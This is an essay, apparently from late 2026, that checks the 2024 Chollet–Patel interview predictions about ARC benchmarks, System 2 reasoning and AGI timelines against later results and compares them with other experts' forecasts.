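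Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had led other companies to stop publishing their research and the excitement it caused about language models had drawn people and money away from other approaches. He recalled that the field moved faster in 2015 and 2016, with about a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. If this diversion halved the yearly chance of success in the example from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the chance of success within ten years would fall from 40 to 22 per cent.

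AGI could still be near even if Chollet's argument is right. A comment under *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the interview, pointed out that the world might already have enough computing power and data. AGI could then follow soon after "one clever idea", which might come at any time. A forecaster who accepted Chollet's argument should therefore have widened their range of likely dates in both directions.

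The scaling view has the opposite implications. If the missing piece is ordinary engineering on top of a pretrained model, then benchmark trends are informative and more spending brings AGI closer. Patel said that scores on earlier benchmarks had crept up through 5, 10, 30 and 40 per cent as computation grew and then shot up, and he asked why ARC should be different. Forecasts based on this view could fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or chips, or models that pass every test but still can't do the work the tests were supposed to represent.

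### The statements of June 2024

The interview contains several statements that someone can now check, although the speakers gave no probabilities and set few deadlines.

| Statement | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet doubts that a language model will score 80% on ARC | June 2025 | Wrong; the o3 preview scored 87.5% in December 2024 |
| Knoop expects ARC to take years to solve | None | Wrong for large commercial models, roughly right for cheap open ones |
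| Patel suggests that training on images will greatly improve ARC scores | June 2025 | Not supported |
| Patel suggests that ARC scores will creep up, then jump | None | Right |
| Patel's friends expect developers to add System 2 | About June 2026 | Right |
| Patel's friends expect AGI | About June 2026 | Wrong by ARC Prize's definition |
| Chollet says a self-driving car will fail in a new city | None | Unsettled |
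| Chollet expects more software engineers than in 2024 | June 2029 | Not yet due |

Chollet said of the ARC puzzles that he was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80% in a year". The o3 preview passed that mark six months later. He could object that it did so only with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and he believed that o3 was more than an ordinary language model. But he had set no limit on cost. He had also said that training on "millions or billions" of similar puzzles would not count, whereas OpenAI acknowledged using only part of a public set of a few hundred. His doubt was misplaced, though he had added that he wasn't ruling the result out.

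Knoop expected ARC to "take years to solve", and he did not expect anyone to win in 2024 the $500,000 prize for reaching 85 per cent. No team passed 85 per cent in the official contest until 2026, and that was on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC took about six months to solve for a company with a large budget, and more than two years for cheap systems built on open models.

Some people thought that models struggled with ARC because they received each grid as a string of numbers. Patel took up this view and raised the possibility that models trained on images from the start would see the patterns within a year. Chollet replied that the grids were small and easy to read as sequences, and that models struggled because the puzzles were unfamiliar. He was right about the format, since ARC Prize still sends the grids as numbers and models learned to solve them in that form once they could reason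 at length.

### System 2 arrived, but AGI is disputed

Patel's friends made two separate forecasts. They expected developers to add System 2 within a couple of years, and o1-preview came out three months later. Patel said they also expected AGI "within the next couple of years", or by about June 2026.

By then no leading developer had persuaded the field that it had built AGI. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman said that AGI was now more of a guiding idea for the company's mission. TNW reports that Knoop said of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

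According to the article on the Chinese site, companies and researchers define AGI in incompatible ways. OpenAI defines it by economic value, Chollet by the efficiency of learning, and Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities. A forecast of AGI within two years could therefore be nearly right under one definition and far off under another. The forecast about System 2 was easier to settle because Patel had described what his friends expected developers to build.

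The first forecast was right and the second was wrong, which also shows that language models lacked more than deliberate reasoning. Someone who thought in 2024 that System 2 was the last obstacle, and that developers would soon overcome it, would have predicted AGI too early.

### Jobs and driving

Chollet's other predictions are harder to connect to his theory. When Patel asked him to imagine that AI had automated remote jobs such as programming within five years, Chollet replied that the world would by then have more software engineers than in 2024. The five years end in June 2029, and the available figures are mixed so far. 虎嗅网 reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than expected. It also cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Neither finding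 is specific to software engineers.

A loss of junior jobs could also be compatible with Chollet's prediction. If people in their early twenties make up a tenth of all software engineers and their number falls by 19 per cent, the profession as a whole shrinks by only 1.9 per cent. Growth of just over 2 per cent among older engineers would make up for that.

Even a clear result in 2029 would be weak evidence about how language models work. Chollet argued that if models could write software for problems they had never seen, "you would not need software engineers anymore". But cheaper software might lead companies to order much more of it, and people would still have to decide what to build and check the results, so the number of engineers could grow even if models handled new problems well. Chollet also accepted that memorisation can automate any job that doesn't change, so the number could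 fall even if models only retrieved stored programs.

For a more direct test, Patel asked how soon a boss would notice that a new programmer was really a language model. "Probably on the first day," Chollet said. That answer looks doubtful now. The article on the Chinese site reports that GPT-6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but only tasks of 70 minutes 80% of the time. The model could often get through a first day undetected, though a boss might well notice its unreliability within a week.

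Chollet said that a self-driving car from the San Francisco Bay Area would fail if somebody dropped it in New York or London, and that developers had to train it for each city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since opened services in other cities, including Austin and Atlanta. It maps and tests in a city before it carries the public there, so these openings don't show how its cars would do without preparation. They do show that a system can spread widely while its developers prepare it for each new place, so Chollet's remark didn't imply that robotaxis would stay in a few cities.

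### Did language models delay AGI?

People still quote Chollet's claim that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presented it in October 2026 as a criticism of the industry's attachment to language models. Chollet made the claim before anyone had released a reasoning model.

The number of years cannot be checked, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT. But part of the reasoning looks weaker now. Chollet had called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI, yet six months later he described OpenAI's o3 as a form of the guided program search he wanted researchers to build. If he was right about o3, the money spent on language models paid for progress on the approach he preferred.

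His complaint about secrecy has held up better, since OpenAI has still published little about how o3 works. But in January 2025 DeepSeek published its training method, which gave other researchers a working way to build reasoning models, so research did not become as closed as he had feared.

### Chollet's conditions for changing his mind

When Patel asked what the next GPT model would have to do to convince him, Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was new relative to its training data. He also wanted the model to pick up new skills efficiently. If he saw this, he would think the technique was "on the path to AGI", which is a weaker claim than saying AGI had arrived.

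Later in the interview, Patel asked whether a model that scored 80 per cent on ARC within a year would put the field on track for AGI. Chollet said, "Quite possibly, yes," but added that its developers should not have tried to anticipate the test when training it. Models have since passed 80 per cent, but developers trained many of the successful systems on large numbers of similar puzzles. Companies have not disclosed enough about their largest models for outsiders to say whether those models meet Chollet's condition.

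The condition about new tasks has a similar problem. Only a model's developer knows what was in its training data, so nobody else can confirm that a task is new to it. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are the best available substitute for tasks confirmed to be new. Astra learned them from scratch and used fewer moves than a typical successful player, but its developers may have trained it on other games of the same general kind. Chollet also never said how many cases would make a critical mass.

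Chollet's reactions suggest that he considers the condition at least partly met. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", which is very close to what he had asked for six months earlier. He added that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI. In January 2026 he and his colleagues credited reasoning systems with some fluid intelligence.

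Efficiency is the part most open to dispute, because Chollet didn't say in the interview whether he would count what a model learned in pretraining. If he would, no frontier model comes close to a person's efficiency.

Chollet said in the interview that a system that solved ARC after learning only core knowledge would probably be "a huge milestone" but not necessarily AGI in itself. This gives him a reasonable defence against people who accuse him of changing his criteria whenever a model passes one of his tests, and ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with it. The later results are harder to reconcile with his statement that getting past local generalisation requires a different type of model, unless a language model that reasons at length already counts as one.

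### His forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

By 2026 Chollet expected models to do well on his benchmarks soon. A Hacker News discussion of Astra, opened by the user intenex, quotes his posts. In February, a month before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, he expected frontier models to saturate it in "about one year". He noted that they did very badly with a minimal harness, but thought scores would rise fast if the large companies targeted the test directly, as he believed they had with ARC-AGI-2.

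After Astra's result in September, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated, and that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Progress was that fast if measured by Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter. With the standard harness, which is closer to the minimal one he had mentioned in February, the best score by November was 81.2 per cent. On that measure, the year he forecast is not yet over, and his forecast could still be about right.

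These posts are about a benchmark and give no date for AGI, but they show how far Chollet's expectations had changed since 2024. He had once thought that a test could remain hard for language models for years because of how the models were built. In 2026 he expected a new test, designed around the weaknesses of the latest models, to last about a year.

ARC Prize also wrongly expected models to need far more moves than people. This error is more revealing because the prediction was about how models learn, and it followed from the idea that they adapt poorly.

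### Learning that lasts

Patel now puts more weight on another limitation, that models can't keep learning on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, notices which ones matter and is usually much more useful after six months. A language model may learn a great deal during one long task, but its parameters are frozen, so it starts the next task without that experience unless some software has saved it. For example, 虎嗅网 points out that Astra invented a compact notation for each game but could not build on it in later tasks.

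His friends had mentioned this problem in 2024. They thought that models learned very efficiently from a prompt, and that to make this learning permanent, a model should talk through what it had read and then train on the result. They expected this to be about as simple as adding System 2. Developers soon added System 2 reasoning, but lasting changes to the parameters have taken longer. The frontier models that ARC Prize tested on the games still had frozen parameters.

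Engineers can give a model something like lasting experience by saving notes, and the best agents already do this. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferred invoice format. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and the model has to find and read the right notes each time. Changing the model's parameters avoids these limits but can damage what the network has already learned, as happened in the small networks that Huang and colleagues trained. Test-time training doesn't solve the problem either, since the systems that used it on the ARC puzzles discarded their parameter changes after each puzzle.

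It is hard to tell how much this limitation holds models back in real work. The article on the Chinese site describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without proper thought, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. A manager who learned from experience might have avoided some of these losses. But the article attributes them to poor judgement, which better memory would not necessarily have corrected.

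The gap gives Chollet's argument a new form. He said in 2024 that people need intelligence because every day brings something they have not prepared for. Models have become much better at handling a new situation while it lasts. Forecasters must now judge whether models also need to retain what they learn from it before they can replace people in long jobs. If they do, AGI again depends on adding an ability, and nobody knows how hard that will be.

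### What other experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result in support of Chollet, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the 2024 interview, because "current approaches" could mean larger pretraining runs or could include the reasoning models that companies had begun to release. Voss links the result to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data, neither of which is a limit on what a fitted curve can do.

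The survey also took place before any model had scored well on ARC-AGI-2, and more than a year before AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics. It shows that most of the researchers surveyed were sceptical about scaling in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of what they think now.

Individual forecasts have moved a lot since then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 because progress in practice had been slower than he expected. The headline of Voss's article, which appeared in October, could suggest that he still held this view. In November, however, he told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. The two dates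 refer to different milestones, but he clearly expected much faster progress in November than he had in January.

In the same discussion, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They used the term to mean a period of rapid AI progress that leaves AI systems more capable than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected. He said he had himself argued that superintelligence could come soon.

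Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when AI systems do AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks each improvement will speed up the next. Erdil doubts this loop would continue long enough to compress ten years of progress into a few months. Neither man's argument depends on whether a neural network can do System 2 thinking.

Kokotajlo accepts that models still need too much data to learn, but he expects AI systems that do AI research to fix this quickly. If AI systems can help look for a missing idea, the earlier calculation changes, and the need for that idea is a much weaker reason to expect a long wait. For example, if the yearly chance of finding it starts at 5 per cent and doubles each year, the chance of finding it within four years is 59 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the yearly chance stays at 5 per cent.

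Other experts reject this way of talking. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He thinks the term does harm when it dominates public discussion, and prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He is objecting to the question, so his view can't be checked against a date. After Astra's release, Marcus predicted more specifically that "loads of problems" would appear when it attempted open-ended real-world tasks.

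### Forecasting from a claimed limit

Chollet was right that the models of 2024 lacked something, but he misjudged how long it would take to add. His argument was about what a network could do after one kind of training, so it gave no evidence of how soon another kind would work. A forecaster who accepts that a system has a limit still needs separate evidence that the limit will last. In this case, companies were already developing the other kind of training when he spoke.

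Low scores were a poor guide to the second claim. Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats the result as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's statement that o3 was AGI. The score showed that o3 lacked an ability people have. But the post also says that many people who expect AGI within five years will inevitably realise they were wrong, and the score gave little support for that prediction. By November 2026 the best model had scored 95.8 per cent on the same test.

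Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the other four, forecasters expected too much too soon. They predicted, for example, that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions are too few to estimate a general error rate, and the site chooses especially high-profile ones. Still, the correct prediction was about a test with a clear marking scheme, while most of the failures were about work or general ability.

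The 2024 interview follows the same pattern. Chollet underestimated how quickly models would pass his tests, and more work remained after System 2 than Patel's friends expected. Patel's friends were the better guide to benchmark scores, but their record is a poor basis for predicting the date of AGI.

Vague wording makes it hard to learn more from these statements. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. If "pretty skeptical" meant a 10 per cent chance that a language model would reach 80 per cent on ARC, Chollet's score is 0.81, which is very bad, but if it meant 40 per cent, his score is only 0.36.

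Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. He told Patel that by then he expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Many commercial games take dozens of hours and have far more complicated rules than the ARC-AGI-3 games. Folding laundry would test Chollet's 2024 claim that a language model in a robot could not cope with the novelty of an ordinary day, although it is only a small part of such a day.
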